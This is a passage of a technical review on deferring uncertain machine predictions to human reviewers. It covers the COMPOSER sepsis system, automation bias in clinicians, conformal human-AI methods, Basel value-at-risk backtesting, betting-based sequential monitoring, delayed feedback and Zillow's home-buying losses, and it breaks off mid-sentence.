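A gate that defers to a human when sets are large will catch unfamiliar images only if those images make the sets larger. Hagos and colleagues also tested this, first by adding noise to the test images and then by giving the networks images of bone marrow cells. The noise enlarged the sets for only one of the three networks, and the bone marrow images did so for only one of the other two. A gate meant to catch unfamiliar images therefore needs a separate check on its inputs, like the one in the COMPOSER sepsis system.

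## Whether human review catches what the gate passes on

Deferring a case to a person reduces harm only if the person decides it better than the machine would have. Let m be the machine's error rate on the deferred cases and h the reviewer's error rate on the same cases. Deferral prevents errors only if

h < m.

Suppose the ward's gate defers 300 decisions and the machine would have got 60 of them wrong, so its error rate m is 20%. If nurses get 10% wrong, they make 30 errors, and deferral prevents 30. If they get 25% wrong, they make 75, and deferral adds 15. At the earlier costs of $50 per review and $5,000 per error, review pays for itself only if the nurses' error rate h is at least one percentage point below m.

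Both error rates have to be measured on the deferred cases. A nurse who errs on 10% of all patients may err far more often on the deferred ones, because patients who are hard for a model to assess are often hard for people too. The nurse's error rate can also change once the gate is running, if calls come faster than staff can handle them or if the message on the screen influences the decision. A hospital therefore can't work out h from records of staff decisions made before it installed the system.

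### How COMPOSER handles unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe three steps, which the system repeats throughout a patient's stay:

1. A neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and the timing of the measurements into a short numerical summary. The design limits the effect of missing data and of one hospital's habits.
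2. The system compares this summary with two stored collections of past cases, one septic and one not. If the summary isn't similar enough to them, the system labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score.
3. Otherwise, a second network turns the summary into a risk score, and a score above a threshold sets off an alarm.

The second step uses conformal prediction to test whether the input is familiar. It doesn't produce an interval or a prediction set for the outcome, so COMPOSER has no coverage guarantee about who will develop sepsis. COMPOSER will score a patient who resembles many past patients even if that patient's outcome is very uncertain. StratCP, by contrast, defers patients whose diagnosis is uncertain.

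Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at two US academic medical centres. Across more than 6 million prediction windows, it labelled as indeterminate about 20% of windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of windows from patients with it. The lower rate for septic patients is desirable because a septic patient without a score gets no warning. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients had an indeterminate result in every window that counted as septic.

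The table compares COMPOSER at the outside hospital with a simpler neural network.

| Unit | False alarms per 100 patient-hours, simpler network | False alarms per 100 patient-hours, COMPOSER | Correct share of alarms, simpler network | Correct share of alarms, COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 29.6 | 4.3 | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Emergency | 17.2 | 3.8 | 13.0% | 13.4% |

False alarms fell by 85.5% in intensive care and 77.9% in the emergency department, but the share of alarms that were correct hardly changed. These results are hard to reconcile. In intensive care, the simpler network gave 77 false alarms for every 23 correct ones. The study set both systems to detect 80% of sepsis cases, so removing 85.5% of the false alarms would leave 11 for every 23 correct ones, and about two-thirds of alarms would be correct. The two measures therefore probably count alarms differently.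 The share of alarms that are correct may matter more to a nurse, and by that measure three in four of COMPOSER's intensive-care alarms were still false.

Some of those false alarms were still useful, since about half were for patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as needing mechanical ventilation, or who developed sepsis later than the alarm predicted. The comparison doesn't show how much the familiarity check helped on its own, because the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's handling of missing data.

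The larger gap is that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score, as Shashikumar and colleagues concede. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, and attaching an action to each group, such as ordering more laboratory tests. Without such an action, an indeterminate patient gets ordinary care with no alarm. The study used past records, so no nurse or doctor acted on the label, and h for these patients is unknown.

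### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied what happened when two emergency departments at UC San Diego began using COMPOSER. The system alerted the nurse when a patient's score was high enough, and the nurse decided whether to tell a physician. The nurses therefore reviewed patients COMPOSER had flagged as high-risk, not those for whom it had withheld a score.

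The study covers 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 before the change and 1,152 in the five months after it. In those five months, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model based on the earlier period. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to about 22 deaths avoided.

More than half of that difference comes from the prediction. Mortality before the change was 10.3%, so the actual fall was 0.8 points, or about nine deaths among 1,152 patients. The other 1.1 points depend on whether mortality would otherwise have risen as predicted. Boussina and colleagues had no comparison group from the same months, because both departments switched to COMPOSER. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. A new alert can also make staff think about sepsis more often, whatever its accuracy, and that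 effect may fade. The researchers didn't look for harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

The alerts might have helped by prompting nurses to notify physicians. In about 55% of cases, the nurse chose "Will Notify MD Immediately", and those patients tended to get antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with typical illness scores, the estimated time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose that response and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "No Infection Suspected". But nurses probably notified physicians about the patients who looked most obviously infected, and those patients might have received antibiotics early anyway.

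The workload was small, with the departments' nurses receiving an average of 1.65 alerts each per month. They closed only 5.9% of alerts without giving a reason. Many hospitals have a harder problem with alarm fatigue, in which staff who get too many false alarms stop responding properly to any alarm. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, in 227,091 hospital stays. The model ranked patients by risk fairly well, but it produced many alerts and few were correct. Its performance also varied widely between institutions.

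### A second look by a language model

In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues describe a later version of COMPOSER that sends uncertain cases to a large language model before it alerts a nurse. It keeps the original risk score, which runs from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.75 produce an alert at once, while scores from 0.5 to 0.75, where most of the original system's alarms were false, go to the language model first.

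The language model searches the doctors' notes for signs and symptoms, such as fever or low blood pressure, and a separate formula uses them to rank 19 conditions by likelihood. The system alerts the nurse if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Separating these steps seems important, because when Shashikumar and colleagues instead asked the language model directly whether each uncertain patient had sepsis, the system detected only 34.4% of cases.

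The full system then ran in the two emergency departments for six weeks in 2024 without showing its alerts to staff. The original COMPOSER and the new version both detected 70.8% of sepsis cases. With the new version, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, and false alarms fell from 3.4 to 0.86 per 100 patient-hours.

The scoring method favours the new version. The system sends an alert if sepsis is anywhere in the top five, and the evaluation counted any such alert as correct for a septic patient. For a patient without sepsis, it counted a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for such a patient, the alert would interrupt a nurse but wouldn't count as a false alarm. However, two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so those alerts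 could have been useful.

The hospitals switched to the new version in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that the share of alerts to which staff replied "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The time to antibiotics didn't change significantly. However, the abstract's totals work out at about 127 alerts a month before the switch and 247 after it, so the number of alerts that received this reply would have risen from about 35 a month to about 50. The earlier deployment study counted 235 alerts a month in its first five months, so the two studies may not have counted alerts in the same way.

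No randomised trial of COMPOSER appears to have been published. The closest is a trial of a different tool in the same two departments, which Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) describe in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*. They randomly assigned 66 physicians either to receive feedback from a language model on whether they had followed the standard steps of sepsis care, or to work as usual. Physicians who got feedback followed the steps for 82.9% of patients, compared with 70.1% for the others, but 30-day mortality didn't differ significantly. With only 301 patients, the trial could easily have missed an effect on deaths. Compliance also rose after COMPOSER's introduction, but this trial shows why higher compliance can't replace evidence about survival.

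### When the machine says it is deferring

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of a gate by simulation. They collect decisions people made without AI, then substitute them for the machine's decisions in the deferred cases. This assumes that people decide deferred cases as they would without the machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states.

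Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. Clinicians saw no AI scores for the first three cases. For the other six, some clinicians saw the AI's score for every condition, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. The table shows treatment decisions about conditions where the AI's score was wrong or the deferral rule had withheld it.

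| | No AI | AI score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the unnecessary treatments caused by wrong scores, but not the missed treatments. With deferral, clinicians left a condition untreated in 42% of cases where it was present, compared with 31% when they had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have focused on the conditions whose scores they could see. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

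The clinicians still met the condition h < m easily, because they were wrong 45% of the time and the withheld scores were wrong 89% of the time. But the researchers had used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. A real gate has to rely on uncertainty, and many of the predictions it withholds will be right. Suppose the machine would have been right in 58% of the deferred cases. A simulation using the clinicians' 62% accuracy would predict that deferral helps, but with their 55% accuracy after a deferral message, it would do harm. The drop from 62% to 55% wasn't statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was.

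Experience with AI may reduce the problem. For clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher after a deferral message than without AI. The increase was 2 points for clinicians who had used one. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so something other than experience could explain the difference.

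### Giving the reviewer a prediction set

A gate can send the reviewer a list of plausible labels along with the case. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial on three classification tasks. Participants received no help, a list with a fixed number of likely labels, or a conformal set. Participants with conformal sets were more accurate than those with fixed lists on all three tasks, but they weren't always faster than those with no help.

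An experiment on labelling photographs found a smaller benefit. According to a blog post by Jessica Hullman, whose lab ran it, the experiment compared 95% conformal sets with the model's single best label and with its ten best labels, both shown with probabilities. On images like those in the training data, the sets offered little advantage and lowered accuracy for some types of image. On distorted images, people with sets were slightly more accurate, although the sets averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. One likely reason is that the sets contained the right label for 95% of the distorted images, compared with 83% for the lists of ten. The sets therefore helped with the kind of images a gate would be most likely to defer, but a list of 61 diagnoses would be too long for a doctor with five minutes per patient.

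Clinical evidence is limited. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies that tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, the information improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain.

Displaying uncertainty can also take up the reviewer's time. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eye movements of 30 pharmacists as they checked whether photographs of pills matched the prescribed drug. Half of them saw a chart of 50 repeated AI predictions, which was narrow when confidence was high and spread out when it was low. Pharmacists with the chart spent longer looking at the original photographs. A designer would want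 this for a doubtful case, but it adds to the workload if it happens for every case.

### Over-reliance and time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It undermines a gate that sends the machine's best guess along with the deferred case, because the reviewer may repeat the machine's error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

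Errors of that size could cancel the benefit of review. Suppose the machine is wrong in 20% of deferred cases, and inexperienced reviewers who see its suggestion are wrong in 80% of those cases and 5% of the rest. Their overall error rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%, the same as the machine's, so the hospital would pay for reviews that don't reduce the number of errors. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for most systems, since it used simulated advice and a high error rate. But a high error rate is most likely in the cases a gate defers.

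Other experiments found smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

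The experts had limited time for half of the images. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied less on it. A gate that defers more cases than its reviewers can comfortably handle puts them under time pressure too.

Reviewers can diagnose a case correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates of breast-cancer risk. When they categorized an image correctly, they still changed the patient's plan to match the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. A hospital that measured only its reviewers' diagnoses would miss these errors.

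Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners ignored correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to accept them. Reviewers who trust a machine too much or too little may be slow to correct this by learning from results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, although its experiments gave them less information than they would have about a real patient.

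### Asking the reviewer first

One way to limit over-reliance is to have reviewers form an opinion before seeing the AI's output. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) summarises a supporting study from *Nature Medicine*, in which people relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before making their own assessment. Explanations written by a language model also made people more confident, even when the model was wrong. Clinicians resisted wrong advice best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

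Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this order of work into a conformal method. A doctor first lists the plausible diagnoses, and the machine then edits the list under two constraints:

- If the doctor's list contains the right diagnosis, the machine may remove it with a probability of at most ε.
- If the doctor's list lacks the right diagnosis, the machine must add it with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

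Noorani and colleagues prove that two probability thresholds produce the shortest lists that meet both constraints. The machine keeps a diagnosis the doctor listed if its probability is above one threshold, and adds an unlisted diagnosis if its probability is above the other. To set the thresholds, the method divides past cases by whether the doctor's list contained the right diagnosis and calibrates on each group separately, much as split conformal prediction does.

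Suppose doctors' lists contain the right diagnosis for 85% of patients, and the hospital chooses ε = 2% and δ = 40%. The final lists then contain it for at least 0.85 × 98% + 0.15 × 60% = 92.3% of patients. In tests on images, medical text and numerical forecasts, the combined sets were smaller than those of the person or the machine alone, had better coverage, or both. A person still has to choose from the final list, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

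The calibration can also become outdated as doctors get used to the machine. They might write shorter lists because they expect it to add what they leave out. Noorani and colleagues therefore offer a second version that adjusts the thresholds after each outcome, as adaptive conformal inference does.

### Legal duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override it and stop the system. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a maximum error rate for reviewers, so a hospital could comply without comparing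 h with m.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

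## How soon failing intervals can be detected

The AI Act sets no maximum error rate, but bank regulators do. A bank that uses its own model to calculate market-risk capital must count the days on which its loss exceeded the 99% value-at-risk (VaR) bound, and too many such days raise its capital requirement. The count covers 250 trading days, about a year, but even that is often too short to tell whether the model is flawed or the bank was unlucky.

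### The Basel count of exceptions

The Basel Committee calls each of these days an exception. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. The committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the possible counts into three zones, each with its own multiplier for the capital requirement.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | Generally none |
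| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Amber | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88, 1.92 | Higher capital requirement |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | Automatic increase, or a ban on using the model |

The bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual profits and losses and once using those it would have had if it had kept the previous day's portfolio, and the larger count applies. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so the bank can't improve its record by losing data.

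The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows how often a given cut-off would lead to the wrong conclusion about a model.

| Cut-off for rejecting a model | Accurate model (99%) rejected | Model with 98% coverage accepted | Model with 97% coverage accepted | Model with 95% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
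| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A cut-off of five exceptions rejects about one accurate model in nine, yet accepts nearly half of the models that have twice as many exceptions as they should. Raising the cut-off rejects fewer accurate models but accepts more inaccurate ones. The Committee refused to use a single cut-off because none keeps both errors low.

Raising coverage from 97% to 99% requires a substantially larger bound. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which introduced the test, notes that the bound would have to rise by nearly 25% if results are normally distributed.

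The amber zone covers exception counts that either an accurate or an inaccurate model could plausibly produce. In this zone, the 1996 framework raises a bank's capital requirement unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The increase is roughly enough to restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage, and if losses are normally distributed, a 98% bound has to rise by about 13% to become a 99% bound. Raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 is also an increase of about 13%.

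The error table is calculated as if exceptions were independent, but they cluster in crises, as in March 2020. The 1996 framework recognized that a single sudden change in markets could cause ten exceptions. It allowed supervisors to respond by asking for a quick update of the model instead of more capital, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

Counting exceptions is also a slow way to detect a failing model. If a model's miss rate jumped from 1% to 3%, five new exceptions would take an average of 167 trading days, or eight months, to appear.

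### A test that allows daily checks

A bank could look at the count every day instead of waiting for the end of the year, but with an ordinary statistical test, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) repeatedly simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and applied a standard test, with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, at five points in each run. The standard test wrongly flagged the coin as biased in 16.5% of runs, compared with 3.1% for a test designed for continuous checking.

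Tests of the second kind work like a series of bets against the claim under test. For a bank that claims a miss rate of at most 1%, one such test runs as follows:

1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. After a day with a miss, multiply the capital by 3.
3. After any other day, multiply it by 0.97/0.99, which is about 0.98.
4. Raise the alarm if the capital reaches 20.

The multipliers compare the claimed miss rate with a suspected rate of 3%. A miss is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, and a hit is 0.97/0.99 times as likely. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

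0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the capital doesn't grow on average.

This keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%. Suppose the betting stops when the capital reaches 20 or on some final day, whichever comes first. Because every bet is fair, the average capital at the end is still 1. The capital is never negative, so if it reaches 20 with probability a, its average must be at least 20a. Therefore 20a ≤ 1, so a is at most 5%. The final day can be arbitrarily late, so the 5% limit holds for as long as the test runs, however often the bank or its supervisor checks the capital. This result is Ville's inequality, which *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) also uses.

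The argument requires only that the probability of a miss each day is at most 1%, given everything that happened before, so the days need not be independent. A model that averages 1% but misses in clusters can therefore set off the alarm more often. This is useful for a gate because the clusters mean that coverage has failed at particular steps.

If the true miss rate is 3%, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of

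0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

a day. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 230 days. The true average is somewhat longer, because the capital usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

The alarm comes much sooner if enough misses occur early. Three misses in the first 17 days are enough, as are four in the first 72 or five in the first 127. The daily test is therefore stricter about early clusters than the amber zone, which a bank enters after five misses, but it is more lenient about a year's total because it needs eight misses by day 250.

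Detection speed also depends on the bet. If the true miss rate is 2%, the same bet takes about 1,500 trading days, or six years. A bet designed for that rate, which doubles the capital after a miss, takes about three years. If the true miss rate is unknown, a monitor can divide its starting capital among several bets, and the combined bet is still fair.

A long calm period makes the test less sensitive. After a year of 250 days with two misses, the capital is down to 0.057, and raising the alarm takes six misses in quick succession instead of three. A bank could reset the capital to 1 each quarter, but every restart would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

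Only better bets or more informative data can shorten these delays. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) proves, for a broad class of models, that any monitor with a valid false-alarm guarantee has a betting counterpart that raises its first alarm no later, whatever the data, so a different kind of test wouldn't remove the delays.

### Why rare harms take longest

The table shows roughly how long the alarm takes for three targets when a system's miss rate has doubled and the monitor uses the bet designed to detect a doubling.

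| Promised miss rate | True miss rate | Steps until the alarm | Misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 67 | 13.5 |
| 1% | 2% | 765 | 15.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 7,745 | 15.5 |

The number of misses hardly changes, but the number of steps grows about tenfold each time. A system that decides every hour completes 67 steps in less than three days, while a bank that sets one bound each trading day takes 31 years to complete 7,745.

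Coelho (2026) proves a similar result for choosing between two forecasters in *Comparing tail forecasts*. The usual score for an interval is its width plus a penalty for a miss. When the outcome falls inside both forecasters' intervals, their scores differ only by the difference in width, which was known beforehand. Only the misses add information, so their number is the effective sample size. In simulations with targets from 80% to 99.5%, a test that allows continuous checking needed about 130 to 240 misses to identify the better forecaster, and this number did not depend strongly on the target.

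In a quiet year, a less conservative forecaster can look better because its bounds are lower and too few misses occur to reveal the danger. Coelho used the Diebold–Mariano test, a common comparison method, on risk forecasts for seven stock indices in windows of 250 days. When the test significantly favoured the less conservative model, its result conflicted with the rest of the record 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more conservative one.

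A hospital that judges a gate by deaths or brain injuries will therefore wait a long time for evidence, and by then patients will have suffered the harm it wanted to prevent. It can instead monitor a more frequent event, such as glucose below 70 rather than below 40, or misses of a 90% interval rather than a 99% one. The Basel rules similarly require individual trading desks to also count exceptions to a 97.5% bound. The substitute is informative only if the frequent and rare failures have the same causes. A fault that appears only in extreme conditions would not show up in the miss rate of the 90% intervals.

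The size of each loss also provides information. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) credits Wang, Wang and Ziegel with a betting test for expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the VaR bound. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) extends the idea to banks that don't report a VaR.

If a bank reports a 99% VaR of $10 million and an expected shortfall of $12 million, its loss should exceed the VaR on 1% of days, and by $2 million on average on those days. A fair bet multiplies the capital by 0.99 on every other day. After a miss, it multiplies the capital by 0.99 plus half the excess in millions of dollars. A $12 million loss roughly doubles the capital, while an $80 million loss multiplies it by 36 and can raise the alarm on its own.

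Coelho proves that data can show a less conservative expected-shortfall forecast to be worse than a more conservative one, but can't show it to be better without an assumption about how large losses can get. Without that assumption, an enormous loss too rare to have appeared in the record could always reverse the ranking.

### Outcomes that arrive late

All these waiting times assume that each outcome is known before the next decision, which is true for a one-day loss bound but not for a five-year survival forecast.

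*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies adaptive conformal inference (ACI) when each outcome arrives τ steps after the forecast. Its version splits the process into τ separate sequences. If the glucose ward made hourly forecasts a day ahead, τ would be 24. The result of Monday's 3 p.m. forecast would adjust Tuesday's 3 p.m. forecast, and each of the other 23 hours would have its own sequence. Each sequence would behave like ordinary ACI but update only once a day.

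The long-run guarantee still holds, but the bound on the coverage gap is τ times as large. With the step size of 0.005 used earlier, ordinary ACI can produce at most 21 more misses than the target number. With 24 separate sequences, the limit is 504.

A single shared interval setting can do better. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates one setting whenever an outcome arrives, up to D rounds late. If every outcome arrives by then, the counting argument for ACI caps the excess at 20 + 0.9D misses, or 41 for a delay of 24 steps. But *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that the setting can overshoot, because the system issues several predictions before it can observe the effect of an update. On the ward, a day's worth of misses could widen the intervals long after the patient had recovered, and nurses would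 get calls about a problem that no longer existed.

Whether a delay matters depends on how long past errors stay informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay, τ, by the process's memory, L, to get the ratio r = τ/L. If each error equals 95% of the previous one plus some noise, L is about 19.5 steps. Errors five steps apart then have a correlation of 0.77, but errors 40 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.13, so feedback delayed by 40 steps provides little information about current conditions. In simulations of 7,000 steps, the ratio explained performance well for errors of this kind. It was less useful when the errors were unpredictable and only their typical size persisted.

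A delay in learning outcomes also increases the number of decisions a failing system makes before anyone knows it is failing. If a company buys 100 homes a day and learns each resale price 90 days later, it has bought 9,000 homes before it can check the first forecast.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Something close to this happened at Zillow, the US property website. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the business depended on forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead, as Fortune (2021) reported.

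Zillow Group (2021) announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to resell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on purchases it had not yet completed. Much of the loss therefore came from purchases completed after the company knew its prices were too high.

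In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). At that rate, about 105 purchases a day, a company would buy about 9,700 homes before it could check a three-month forecast and 19,400 before it could check a six-month one. The wait was also getting longer, because a shortage of renovation and resale capacity had pushed some closings into the fourth quarter. By then Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported, citing Bloomberg.

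Zillow discovered the problem before it had sold all the homes, by comparing purchase prices with newer estimates of resale prices, and took a write-down. A gate can also detect failures early by checking whether a later, better-informed forecast still falls inside the original interval. The later forecast can also be wrong. Zillow Group reported lower fourth-quarter losses on its homes than it had expected, although the segment's pre-tax loss for all of 2021 was still $881 million.

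Zillow's announcement of the closure gives no prediction intervals, coverage figures or rule for sending purchases to human review. The closest evidence is Zillow Group's (2021) statement on that day's earnings call that its forecasts had missed in both directions by much more than it had modelled as possible. This suggests that its range of plausible prices was too narrow, but doesn't establish that Zillow had an interval for each home or that a review rule based on such intervals would have stopped the purchases.

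Zillow's published accuracy figures don't settle the question either. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the median error of its public estimates as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for off-market homes. If errors for off-market homes were normally distributed, a 90% interval would be about ±18%. The figures also describe estimates of current value, whereas Zillow Offers needed to predict prices several months ahead.

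The large number of purchases probably gave less protection than it seemed to. Errors about individual homes largely cancel out over thousands of purchases, but an error about the direction of the whole market affects all of them. A quarter with 9,680 purchases is therefore closer to one test of the market forecast than to 9,680 separate tests. A confidence score for each home, like those that mortgage lenders use, wouldn't reveal a shared error unless it allowed for future market movements.

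### Sellers who know more than the model

There is little direct evidence that adverse selection caused Zillow's losses, though it is a common explanation. Adverse selection here means that owners knew things about their homes that the model didn't account for, and accepted mainly the offers that were too high. Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* reports the opinion of a rival company's co-founder that Zillow had this problem. Forecasts missed in both directions, which suggests that market movements were at least part of the cause.

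A coverage check can miss this mechanism. Suppose a company offers each owner exactly what its model estimates, the errors are symmetric, and the 90% intervals are well calibrated over all homes. In the extreme case, every owner knows the home's true value and accepts only an offer above it, so half of the owners accept. They include the owners of all the homes worth less than the bottom of their interval. Those homes are 5% of all homes but 10% of the homes the company buys. No home it buys is worth more than the top of its interval. Coverage among purchases is therefore still 90%, but every miss is an overpayment. If the standard deviation of the errors is 5%, the company overpays by about 4% on average.

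An auditor would find this by counting outcomes below the interval separately from those above it. Basing offers on the lower end of the interval would also help, but owners would then reject more offers, and those they accepted would again be for the homes the model overvalued most.

Estimates can also influence the prices used to check them. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models how home sale prices and a pricing algorithm evolve together. If an owner sets the asking price from a published estimate and a buyer uses the same estimate to decide what to offer, the sale price can end up close to the estimate even when the estimate is wrong. The interval then contains the sale price partly because the algorithm influenced that price.

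### Outcomes that the decision changes or hides

The same problem occurs in hospitals. Suppose a patient's glucose forecast is 62, with an interval of 44 to 80. A nurse stops the insulin drip and gives sugar, and an hour later the reading is 95. The log records a miss, but the forecast may have been right about what would have happened without treatment. If ACI treats this as an error, it widens the next interval and causes more calls. Treatment can also hide a real error by bringing the patient's glucose into a range that was wrongly predicted.

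A hospital can avoid some of this by forecasting the outcome of each possible action separately and checking only the forecast for the action that staff took. This check is still incomplete because staff choose the action based on the patient's condition. Patients kept on an insulin drip are more stable than those taken off it, so good coverage in the first group is weak evidence of good coverage in the second.

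Errors are harder to detect in lending. Defaults will eventually expose a model that is too optimistic about some applicants. But if the model is too pessimistic, the lender will decline those applicants and never find out that it was wrong. Retraining on approved loans can't correct that mistake, however many years of data the lender collects.

Deferral can also hide the outcomes of cases the machine handles. The hospital often learns the correct answer when a person examines a deferred case, but nobody checks the others. Deferred cases are harder than average, so the machine's error rate on them can't be used to estimate its error rate on the rest.

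The remedy depends on what the system observes. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) surveys several cases where feedback is partial. A 2025 method by Ge, Bastani and Bastani covers the case where the system receives the right label only if its prediction set contained it, as when a doctor picks a diagnosis from a suggested list. Another 2025 method handles outcomes that are revealed at random, with probabilities the system doesn't control.

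Skalse and colleagues' own method, OCPQ, is for the hardest case, in which the system never learns the outcome of any decision it makes. It works as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability ε, ask a person for the correct label instead of making a prediction.
2. Otherwise, issue a prediction set. Choose its threshold at random from a list, favouring thresholds that have scored well.
3. After each request, work out how every threshold on the list would have done on that case, and divide its loss by ε to make up for the cases nobody checked.

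Cases are selected for labelling purely at random, so the labelled cases represent the unlabelled ones. The proof holds for any sequence of cases fixed in advance, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the algorithm.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. After T cases with M possible thresholds, expected coverage is at least

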